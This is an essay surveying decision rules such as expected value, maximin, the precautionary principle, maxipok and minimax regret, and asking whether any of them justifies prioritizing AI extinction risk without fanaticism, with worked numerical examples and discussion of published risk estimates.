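# Can maximin, minimax regret or risk-averse decision rules justify prioritizing AI extinction risk without fanaticism?

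## Expected value, fanaticism and the size of the AI risk

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety believe that preventing human extinction from AI should take priority over most other causes. One argument for this uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that 10^16 people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a project cuts the probability of extinction by 10^-12, or one in a trillion. The project saves 10^16 × 10^-12 = 10,000 lives in expectation. A charity that could save 1,000 people for certain with the same money would have a tenth of the project's expected value.

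The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in 2013 with far larger figures, in a passage that Tarsney quotes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023). Bostrom estimates that a future civilization could support at least 10^52 lives in digital form and gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being right. Even so, Bostrom values a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives. (Multiplied out, the figures give 10^30 lives, which is larger still.)

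Critics call such reasoning fanatical. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. The corresponding view about harms is that a tiny probability of a bad enough outcome outweighs any sure good. Other decision rules also seem to favour caution about AI, including rules based only on the worst case, rules for unknown probabilities, and rules that allow for risk aversion. Whether we need them depends on what is wrong with fanaticism and whether the case for worrying about AI involves it.

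### The mugger and the devil

The best-known illustration is *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this arrow notation, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. Yudkowsky worried about formal versions of Occam's razor, which give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its description is. A short sentence can name an enormous number, so the stakes of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Someone who maximizes expected value therefore seems bound to pay. Bostrom retold the story in 2009 as a fictional dialogue. According to the entry on the case at the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, the known paradoxes of infinity don't explain the problem, because the mugger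 needs no infinite rewards, unlike Pascal's original wager about God.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why it is hard to simply refuse to be fanatical. A dying person holds a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by a tenth of one percent, which looks like an excellent trade. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

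The particular numbers don't matter. If each step cuts the probability by 1% of its current value, the chance of any payoff after n steps is 0.99^n, and about 2,300 steps bring it down to one in ten billion.

In general form the argument runs as follows. Start with a sure payoff of any size. Suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then there is a chain of prospects, each better than the one before, that ends at a probability as small as one likes. If "better than" is transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), the last prospect beats the sure payoff. That leaves three positions:

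- Recklessness, which is nearly the same thing as fanaticism, accepts the whole chain.
- Timidity breaks the chain: at some point no increase in the payoff, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Intransitive preferences allow every link to be an improvement while the last ticket is no better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas find all three deeply unpalatable and do not pick one. They add that the same argument works for harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness. Extinction arguably falls under the version for goods, because in the opening calculation it is bad for preventing good lives. The loss is therefore limited only if the value of a long and good future is limited.

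Recklessness causes problems beyond the mugging. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble that a reckless agent would prefer to every one of its possible outcomes, so the agent would always trade the winnings for a new ticket. They also argue that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. A civilization that reasoned this way might put nearly all its resources into research on infinite payoffs when it could have built a utopia, even as it became more and more certain that the research was hopeless.

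### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) accepts the fanatical verdict anyway. Its test case is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain with bednets or fund speculative research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks that the research is the better choice, and that the intuition against it deserves little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

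The positive case for fanaticism does not assume expected value theory. One argument for it relies on the principle that doubling every payoff in two gambles should not change how they rank. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept that, in some cases, an astronomical payoff at one probability is no better than a trivial payoff at an imperceptibly higher probability.

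Suppose a risky gamble is no better than a safe one. Now add to both the total value of the ancient Egyptians' lives, which is uncertain and which neither choice can affect. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, the risky option now has at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance for some levels. Stochastic dominance, a principle that almost nobody denies, then implies that the risky option is better. An opponent of fanaticism must therefore let uncertainty about ancient Egypt reverse a decision about bednets.

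Rejecting fanaticism has even stranger results if research could remove the uncertainty. Wilkinson moves the example to the Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. The opponent of fanaticism now prefers the risky option but knows they would stop preferring it whatever the excavations found.

These arguments are strong against anyone who thinks that value adds up across all lives at all times, as Wilkinson assumes for the purpose of the argument. Wilkinson offers parallel versions for other theories of value but concedes that they are somewhat weaker. The philosophers Russell and Goodsell have objected to the Egyptian argument, and Wilkinson answers them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

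### Two ways out, and what they cost

Economists have traditionally avoided fanaticism by bounding utility, the number that expresses how much an outcome counts in a decision. If utility has a ceiling, then beyond some point a bigger payoff adds almost nothing, and the devil's later offers lose their appeal. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a drawback with two coin tosses. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 happy years already come very close to the ceiling, someone with bounded utility may have to choose the first toss, because the extra second of misery lowers expected utility more than multiplying the happy years by 10^70 raises it. And if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, helping anyone on Earth achieves almost nothing when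 distant galaxies already contain enough flourishing.

The other traditional remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. The simplest form fails because one can divide any outcome into versions so specific that each falls below the threshold. A better form, tail discounting, sets aside the best and worst extremes of each option up to some fixed total probability and uses them only to break ties. But it still needs a threshold. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls a trillionth of a percent below the threshold will count for no more than a chance of creating a single life that is two trillionths of a percent higher.

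Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. He may well be right about the devil's tickets, but this settles little about AI. Setting decision theory aside removes one argument for prioritizing AI extinction risk, and anyone who does so still has to decide how much effort the risk deserves.

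### Is the AI case a mugging?

A Pascal's mugging requires a tiny probability, and AI risk involves two probabilities. The baseline probability is the probability that AI causes human extinction without a given person's action or a given policy. The difference probability is the probability that this action or policy determines whether extinction happens. The baseline might be 10% while a single donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction.

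Published estimates of the baseline are mostly not tiny, but they depend heavily on who gives them. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The respondents work on this risk, and the question covers more than extinction. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

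In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, a wider group of forecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. Those estimates are now four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the tournament's numbers and argue that governments should not act on any of them. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids with physics and a record of smaller impacts, but nobody has such a model for technology and its governance. Forecasters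 are left with personal judgement, and the estimates of a high-end AI expert and a low-end superforecaster in the tournament differ by a factor of at least 100.

Track records can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A habit of inflating rare risks is therefore practically undetectable. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the habit is common, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. They also see Pascal's wager in the argument that extinction has an unfathomably large negative value, so preventing it must always come first.

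Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that 3% or 25% should not be treated as a measurement. But they do not show that the true figure is tiny, and without that the charge of Pascal's mugging fails. The uncertainty also affects their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader commented under the essay that they can hardly be confident of this if the probabilities are as obscure as they claim. Another reader doubted that a baseline exists at all, since companies work on making AI controllable simply in order to sell it, and no one can say what an absence of precautions would look like. Defining the baseline relative to one person or policy eases that difficulty, because the baseline then includes everyone else's precautions.

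Several defenders of work on existential risk say that their argument never relied on tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks paying the mugger is a mistake, and has said that people worried about existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts. In Yudkowsky's view, some interventions have at least a medium probability of working, and these should be funded first. The EA Forum entry says that people misapply the label "Pascal's mugging" to any high-stakes case, whatever its probability, and compares work on existential risk to voting. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to name a principle that would rule out such work without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction would still come first if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

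That distinction seems right. A baseline risk of several percent answers the objection that AI extinction is as far-fetched as the threat in Pascal's mugging, but it does not justify the opening calculation, in which the effort has a one-in-a-trillion chance of changing the outcome and only the size of the future supports the conclusion.

Tarsney shows that the standard remedies for fanaticism give less protection here than one might expect. Humanity could survive or go extinct with or without a given effort to reduce the risk, just as a candidate could win or lose with or without a given vote. The choice is between a sure benefit and a small change in a middling probability. If an effort lowers the risk of extinction from 0.5 to just under 0.5, no outcome is improbable enough for tail discounting to ignore, so someone who discounts tails ends up as fanatical as someone who maximizes expected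 value.

Bounded utility can even strengthen the case for prioritizing extinction risk. For someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and flourish, a sure benefit such as saving one life adds little expected utility, because the world will probably be near the upper bound anyway. Preventing extinction still adds a lot, because it moves the world from far below the bound to just under it.

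Tarsney proves that any rule that always prefers a large enough sure benefit to a small enough shift in probability leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose there are n equally likely states of the world and a series of n trades. Each trade makes the outcome drastically worse in one state, a different one each time, and one notch better in all the others. If n is large, someone who always ignores small shifts accepts every trade, and the outcome ends up one notch worse in every state than at the start. Someone who ignored shifts below 10^-15 would need at least 10^15 trades to complete the cycle, so the practical danger is slight. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these comparisons unranked.

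### Two options and a test

A simple example can be used to compare decision rules. A government must choose between two policies on advanced AI, Proceed and Restrict. All the numbers are invented, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best future.

| | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 (extinction) |
| Restrict | 70 | 60 |

Let p be the probability that AI is uncontrollable. Proceed has an expected value of 100(1 − p), and Restrict has an expected value of 70(1 − p) + 60p, or 70 − 10p. Restrict has the higher expected value when 70 − 10p > 100 − 100p, or p > 1/3. At p = 0.1, the expected values are 90 for Proceed and 69 for Restrict. At p = 0.5, they are 50 and 65.

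The government in the example controls the outcome, so its baseline and difference probabilities are both p. A campaigner who raises the chance of restriction by one in a million has a difference probability of p divided by a million. The sign of the campaigner's expected contribution still depends on whether p is above one third.

A decision rule passes the fading test if the priority it gives to AI extinction risk shrinks to nothing as p, the baseline probability of that extinction, falls towards zero, so that the rule stops favouring Restrict once p is low enough. A rule that fails still favours Restrict when p is one in a billion or one in 10^100.

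With the payoffs in the table, expected value passes, since Restrict loses its advantage when p falls to one third and trails by almost 30 points when p is close to zero. But this threshold depends on the stakes. It equals the points lost by restricting if AI is controllable (30), divided by the sum of that loss and the points saved by restricting if AI is not (60). If restricting saved 3 million points instead of 60, the threshold would drop to about 1 in 100,000. For any fixed stakes, the priority disappears below some probability, but if value has no upper limit, large enough stakes can restore it at any probability above zero.

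## Guarding against the worst case: maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin, the simplest rule that puts safety first, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example of the government deciding on advanced AI, the worst outcome of Proceed is extinction, worth 0, and the worst outcome of Restrict is worth 60. Maximin therefore favors Restrict. The probability p that AI is uncontrollable does not affect this result, which is the same whether p is one in two or one in 10^100.

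Maximin therefore fails the fading test, even without enormous stakes. Suppose restriction were so damaging that Restrict scored 1 in both states. Expected value would then favour it only if p were above 99%, but maximin would favour it at any p above zero, because 1 is more than 0. Anyone who applied maximin everywhere to avoid fanaticism would end up with something more extreme. Its more careful defenders reserve it for special circumstances, so the question is whether AI is such a case.

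### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for principles that protect the worst-off. Rawls called the rule unusual and thought it made most sense in situations with three features:

- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
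- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to sharpen the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty definitions of the principle, from truisms to demands for a complete change of policy. Under Gardiner's "core" version, we should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are realistic.

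Gardiner illustrates the idea with two options. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A might be the better choice given good evidence that it almost always pays the $100. But choosing A looks foolhardy for someone who has no such evidence and little use for the extra $50.

Economists objected to Rawls that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under Knightian uncertainty, where people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities, because the objection assumes those probabilities are available. It regains some force when people know a rough range, such as a 0.02% to 0.05% probability of disaster.

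Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both fitted the core principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle matches our intuitions about such cases, and Sunstein says the crop example now looks badly out of date. That should worry anyone who applies the principle to a new technology.

### How well AI fits the conditions

AI comes close to meeting the first condition. Published estimates of the risk vary widely and rest on personal judgement. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

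Yet Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. In the example, a government confident that p is between 40% and 90% could decide without a more precise estimate, because the whole range is above the threshold of one third. A range of 1% to 50% would not settle the decision, but it is still information, and maximin ignores it.

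The second condition is the hardest to meet. Restriction loses 30 points if AI would have been controllable, and Sunstein expects that removing AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A supporter of restriction can reply that a ten-year delay would only postpone most of these gains, and that narrower AI systems could deliver some of them anyway. A permanent ban would therefore violate the condition much more clearly than a pause.

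People who worry about extinction because the future could be vast face a further difficulty. Their expected value argument depends on caring a great deal about the difference between a modest future and one with 10^52 lives. They therefore cannot also claim to care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, unless restriction leaves the vast future possible.

If the second condition holds completely, maximin is right but trivial, since hardly anyone would refuse to pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we lose by avoiding it. Under maximin, we would ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Sunstein thinks we could reasonably allow it if the $10 million loss would not be serious. For catastrophes of unknown probability, including those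 from AI, he finds strong protective measures reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. This advice is sensible, but it departs from maximin by weighing costs against benefits.

Proceed clearly meets the third condition because it could lead to extinction. But the argument also requires that restriction guarantee a tolerable outcome, which the example simply assumes by giving restriction a minimum of 60.

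Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, favoured caution even where the possible gains are large. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that prophecies of doom deserve more weight than prophecies of bliss when humanity's existence is at stake. Under his "heuristics of fear", we should imagine what we might lose, because we recognize evils more easily than goods and often learn what we value only when something threatens it. He had a separate reason for giving bad prophecies priority, which was that modern technology takes large steps that may leave no chance of correction, whereas evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive its mistakes. Jonas thought that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity, least of all for improvements that we could live without.

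### When precaution is dangerous too

Sunstein objects mainly that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle against creating risks forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

One reply, in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, is to apply the precautionary principle only to dangers that can spread through a whole system. Crossing a road can at worst get someone run over, which is terrible but limited, so the principle doesn't forbid it. This deals with the ordinary side effects of regulation, such as higher prices, but doesn't help if restriction could itself lead to extinction.

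The problem appears when the example includes a third state, in which humanity faces another extinction threat, perhaps an engineered pandemic, that only advanced AI could avert.

| | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable | Only advanced AI averts another extinction threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 (extinction) | 90 |
| Restrict | 70 | 60 | 0 (extinction) |

Both options now have a worst case of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. A common way to break such ties is to compare the second-worst outcomes. These are 90 for Proceed and 60 for Restrict, so the extended rule ranks Proceed higher.

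The likelihood of the third state doesn't affect what the extended maximin rule recommends, and a rule that ignores probability can favour recklessness as easily as caution. Suppose that the third state has a probability of one in a billion and that AI has a 50% chance of being uncontrollable. Restrict still has the higher expected value, about 65 to Proceed's 50, but the rule switches to Proceed because of the third state.

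Neil Manson generalized the point in 2002, targeting a "catastrophe principle" on which the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a remedy. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner, 2004) reports that Manson compared this principle with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued for belief in God from the chance of an infinite reward, and critics answered that some other god might punish that belief. Likewise, anyone can imagine a catastrophe that the remedy would cause. For example, a ban on AI might start a nuclear war between a country that enforces it and a country that breaks it.

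The mathematician Olle Häggström, who takes existential risk seriously, argued in a 2016 book that religious threats of damnation have much poorer evidence behind them than the main scenarios for human extinction. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, objects that this assumes an arbitrary cut-off. It is also hard to reconcile with the case for prioritizing existential risk, which is that we should take very uncertain dangers seriously because the harm would be so large. Munthe is right that no exact cut-off has an obvious justification, but threats can still differ greatly in credibility, which is enough for Häggström's reply.

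### Does "realistic" mean "probable"?

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude invented catastrophes. A regulator could apply it without numbers, by asking whether a threat has a plausible mechanism and whether informed people take it seriously. Extinction caused by AI passes this test. A threat that *only* advanced AI could avert is harder to defend, though not absurd. But a regulator who rejects that threat is judging it much less likely than the danger from AI, so the requirement reintroduces at least rough comparisons of probability.

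The filter also changes the result of the fading test. Maximin with a filter does stop prioritizing AI extinction once p is low enough, but the priority disappears all at once. If the cutoff were one in a million, the rule could justify giving up 99 of the 100 points for a risk slightly above it but not even one point for a risk slightly below it.

Such a threshold is also hard to apply to a technology that develops in many small steps. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that each decision to build or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add very little risk. Suppose that regulators act on risks above 1%, and that each of 1,000 releases carries an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Each release is far below the threshold, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. The precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge the releases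 singly or together. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge each decision singly, given how they have handled climate change.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a related result. Given some technical assumptions, a principle that ignores catastrophic risks below a threshold must sometimes rank whole policies differently from how it ranks their parts. Instead of assessing products or regions one at a time, a regulator would then have to jointly assess every policy it will ever consider, which is not feasible.

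### Peterson's incoherence result

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent when stated precisely. Under Peterson's first version, we should prefer whichever act is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and be indifferent if the likelihoods are equal. We should therefore be indifferent between two policies that each carry a 1% risk of extinction, even if the first also has a 90% chance of recession and a 9% chance of prosperity, and the second reverses those two figures. But the second policy is better if we accept the condition Peterson calls covariance, that it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely when all else is equal.

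The obvious repair is to let other considerations decide when the risks of catastrophe are equal. Peterson's second version of the principle has no indifference clause, and it ignores negligible risks and small differences in risk. Stefánsson strengthens Peterson's theorem against this version. Suppose the principle ignores differences below one percentage point, and enough extra prosperity can make up for an added half point of extinction risk. Twenty such trades, each an improvement, lead from a policy with a 1% risk to one with an 11% risk. Yet the principle ranks the first policy above the last, so the preferences form a cycle, a problem much like the one with the devil's tickets.

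Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, objected that Peterson's assumptions were too narrow. They did not allow for deep enough uncertainty or for outcomes whose values we cannot compare, which is when people most want a precautionary principle. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, then proved versions of both of Peterson's results that allow for such uncertainty and such outcomes. One of Stewart's examples of this uncertainty is whether slowing AI research would help prevent extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives.

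These theorems don't show that maximin contradicts itself. Maximin violates covariance only when someone can say which outcomes are more likely, so a defender can keep the rule for cases of complete ignorance. Stefánsson agrees that his results don't apply to those cases, but thinks we are almost never in them. Limiting maximin to complete ignorance is awkward for Gardiner's approach to AI, because anyone who knows enough to call AI extinction realistic, and the dangers of restricting AI unrealistic, is no longer completely ignorant. Daniel Steel, who defends the precautionary principle, accepts the theorems but rejects some of their conditions. His position is consistent, but it gives up principles that most decision theorists find attractive.

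### The price of precaution

Even a coherent principle needs a limit on how much we should spend. Munthe calls the problem of setting one the black hole challenge. If human extinction gives us extraordinarily strong reasons to act, we seem never to have a reason to stop, and each existential risk could take everything we have. Minimizing costs doesn't help, because we can find the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety without knowing how much safety to buy. Sunstein describes a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability. After paying to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left for a very bad but survivable danger with a 90% chance of occurring.

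Munthe suggests two limits on precaution. The first is an absolute standard for when a situation is "good enough", beyond which further precautions become much harder to justify. For example, we need not close public services or neglect clean drinking water to prepare for an escape to other stars. The second is to fix stopping points before a project starts, for the practical reasons that people hesitate to begin large projects with no clear end and rarely stop once they have begun. Munthe slightly prefers the second, although it leaves the stopping points somewhat arbitrary. Either limit would have to come from outside maximin, which doesn't restrict what we give up to avoid the worst case.

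### Maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok rule sounds like maximin but works differently. It says to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially.

In the example with three states, let q be the probability that only advanced AI averts another extinction threat. If we count every outcome except extinction as OK, the probability of an OK outcome is 1 − p under Proceed and 1 − q under Restrict. Maxipok therefore favors Restrict when p is greater than q and Proceed when p is smaller. This improves on maximin, which cannot compare the two dangers. But if q is zero, maxipok taken strictly still favors Restrict at any p above zero, however much good that sacrifices, so it fails the fading test.

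Bostrom rejected maximin in the 2013 paper that also contains the argument from 10^52 lives. He argues that we cannot remove every risk of extinction, since a physical catastrophe that began in a distant galaxy could destroy us at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever we do, and under maximin we should choose the action that is best if extinction is coming. This implies that we should all be having a party, which Bostrom considers implausible.

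MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Against Maxipok* (2026), and at greater length in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), that maxipok leaves out too much. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but make the whole future 5% less valuable through authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, but the government is still the better choice under maxipok because it lowers the risk of extinction.

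Maxipok would be a good guide if almost all possible futures were either excellent or nearly worthless, an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any decent civilization would eventually approach the best possible form. They reply that a dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, and that groups with different values might divide the resources of space between them, producing futures of every quality in between. They also expect that decisions made this century about AI, digital beings and global institutions could become permanent. Their argument seems sound against treating extinction risk as the only priority, but it does not show that the risk is unimportant. They say that reducing it still matters, and one of their proposals is to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, through international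 agreements.

### Is waiting safe?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disputes the assumption that restriction secures an acceptable minimum. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligence might cure ageing and protect us from other threats to our survival, as in the third state of the example.

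The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x can be as high as 97%.

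That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of 33%. The choice between now and never also omits waiting while safety research reduces the danger. When Bostrom adds that option, many versions of the model favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The best delay is longer when people value extra years less the more they already have. Most people seem to feel this way, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

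In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, and that it considers their well-being rather than their preferences, which for most people are quite different. If asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most people would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom openly limits the paper to existing people and leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but Häggström thinks publishing in this order is itself irresponsible.

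Whether waiting meets Rawls's condition of an acceptable guaranteed minimum depends on who counts. Waiting guarantees nothing acceptable to an 80-year-old who cares only about living longer. But it may well secure a tolerable minimum for someone who cares about humanity over many generations, if other extinction risks stay low, because the species can continue while individuals die of old age.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but he would not require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. Probability would still matter under this requirement, because people would presumably be more willing to consent if they thought the risk was low.

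## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown: minimax regret, ambiguity aversion and fat tails

Maximin ignores the benefits that people give up by playing safe. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that counts them, called minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that Savage was reviewing a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin, and that Savage thought considering only the worst case was too pessimistic. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available option in a given state of the world. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

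In the example of the government deciding on advanced AI, if AI is controllable, Proceed is the better policy and Restrict has a regret of 100 − 70 = 30. If AI is uncontrollable, Restrict is better and Proceed has a regret of 60 − 0 = 60. Restrict has the smaller maximum regret, so under minimax regret the government should restrict.

Maximin gives the same answer here, but the two rules can disagree when caution means giving up a large benefit. In the earlier case where Restrict scores only 1 in both states, its largest regret is 99, against 1 for Proceed, so minimax regret favours Proceed even though maximin favours Restrict. Minimax regret also avoids Bostrom's objection that a catastrophe in a distant galaxy might kill us whatever we do, because neither policy has any regret in that state and so the state doesn't affect the comparison.

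The rule still does not use p, the probability that AI is uncontrollable, so it fails the fading test. With two options and two states, it always picks the same option as an expected value calculation that gives each state a 50% chance. It therefore treats a danger with a one in 10^100 chance the same as one with a 50% chance. If the loss from extinction includes 10^52 future lives, it outweighs almost any sacrifice.

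### The lists of states and options

Suppose we add back the state in which only advanced AI can avert another extinction threat, where Proceed scores 90 and Restrict scores 0. Restrict's largest regret rises to 90 while Proceed's stays at 60, so minimax regret now favors Proceed, however improbable that state is.

Adding an option can have the same effect. Take the original two states and let the government also consider an all-out race to build AI. If AI is controllable, the race leads to a future far better than the other policies could reach, worth 180. If not, it leads to something worse than extinction, worth −60. The regrets are then:

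| | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Restrict | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Race | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The smallest maximum regret now belongs to Proceed. Adding the race to the list has changed the government's choice from Restrict to Proceed, even though the race itself ranks last.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) compare this kind of effect to a spoiler candidate in an election. They think it is a strong reason not to measure policies by regret, because the way we divide policies into options is largely arbitrary. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have defended regret by arguing that decision makers want choices that won't look foolish beside the alternatives they had. That fairly describes what many officials want, but using regret would let anyone who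 opposes restriction change the advice by describing a more extravagant race as an option.

Mogensen and Thorstad add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect that made Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if nothing could have prevented it, even though every policy would then have zero regret.

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) address the problem of which states to count. They give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, whereas standard decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible. These degrees need not add up to one, so we can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously. Their version of minimax regret multiplies the regret in each state by that state's degree of membership.

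In the example, if the two original states have a membership of 1 and the other extinction threat has a membership of m, the largest weighted regret is 60 for Proceed and the greater of 30 and 90m for Restrict. Restrict therefore wins when m is below two thirds, so a far-fetched threat can no longer reverse the decision.

This also lets the rule pass the fading test. With only the original states, Restrict loses its advantage once the membership of uncontrollable AI falls below one half, because 60 times the membership is then less than 30. But expected value gives the same condition if we treat the memberships as odds. A government that can't say how probable uncontrollable AI is may find its degree of membership no easier to state. Dominitz and Manski say the main open question is whether decision makers will find the concept useful, and they plan to study this.

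The same repair doesn't work for maximin. If all outcomes have positive values, multiplying them by membership makes a state look worse the less seriously we take it, so a state with zero membership becomes the worst case for every option.

Dominitz and Manski also allow for a "residual" state for whatever nobody has thought of. We don't know how options would perform there, but we may be able to put a bound on how much worse one could be than another. Suppose AI is controllable in every scenario the government can describe, so Restrict has a regret of 30. In the residual state, suppose Proceed does no better than Restrict and might do up to 60 points worse. Restricting is justified if the residual state has a membership of at least one half. If Proceed might do up to 3 million points worse, a membership of 1 in 100,000 is enough, so very large stakes can still decide the choice even when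 the membership is very small.

### When we know only a range

A government may know more than a list of states. It might be confident that p is between 5% and 50% but unable to narrow it down. Economists call this ambiguity, and most people dislike it. The legal scholar Daniel Farber describes the classic experiment in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022). One urn contains half red balls and half blue, and another contains both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can explain this, because anyone who thinks the unknown urn has fewer red balls than blue should prefer that urn when betting on blue.

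Farber concedes that this may be irrational in a laboratory but thinks it can be reasonable elsewhere. If two models of a situation disagree completely, we probably don't understand it, and the truth may differ from both.

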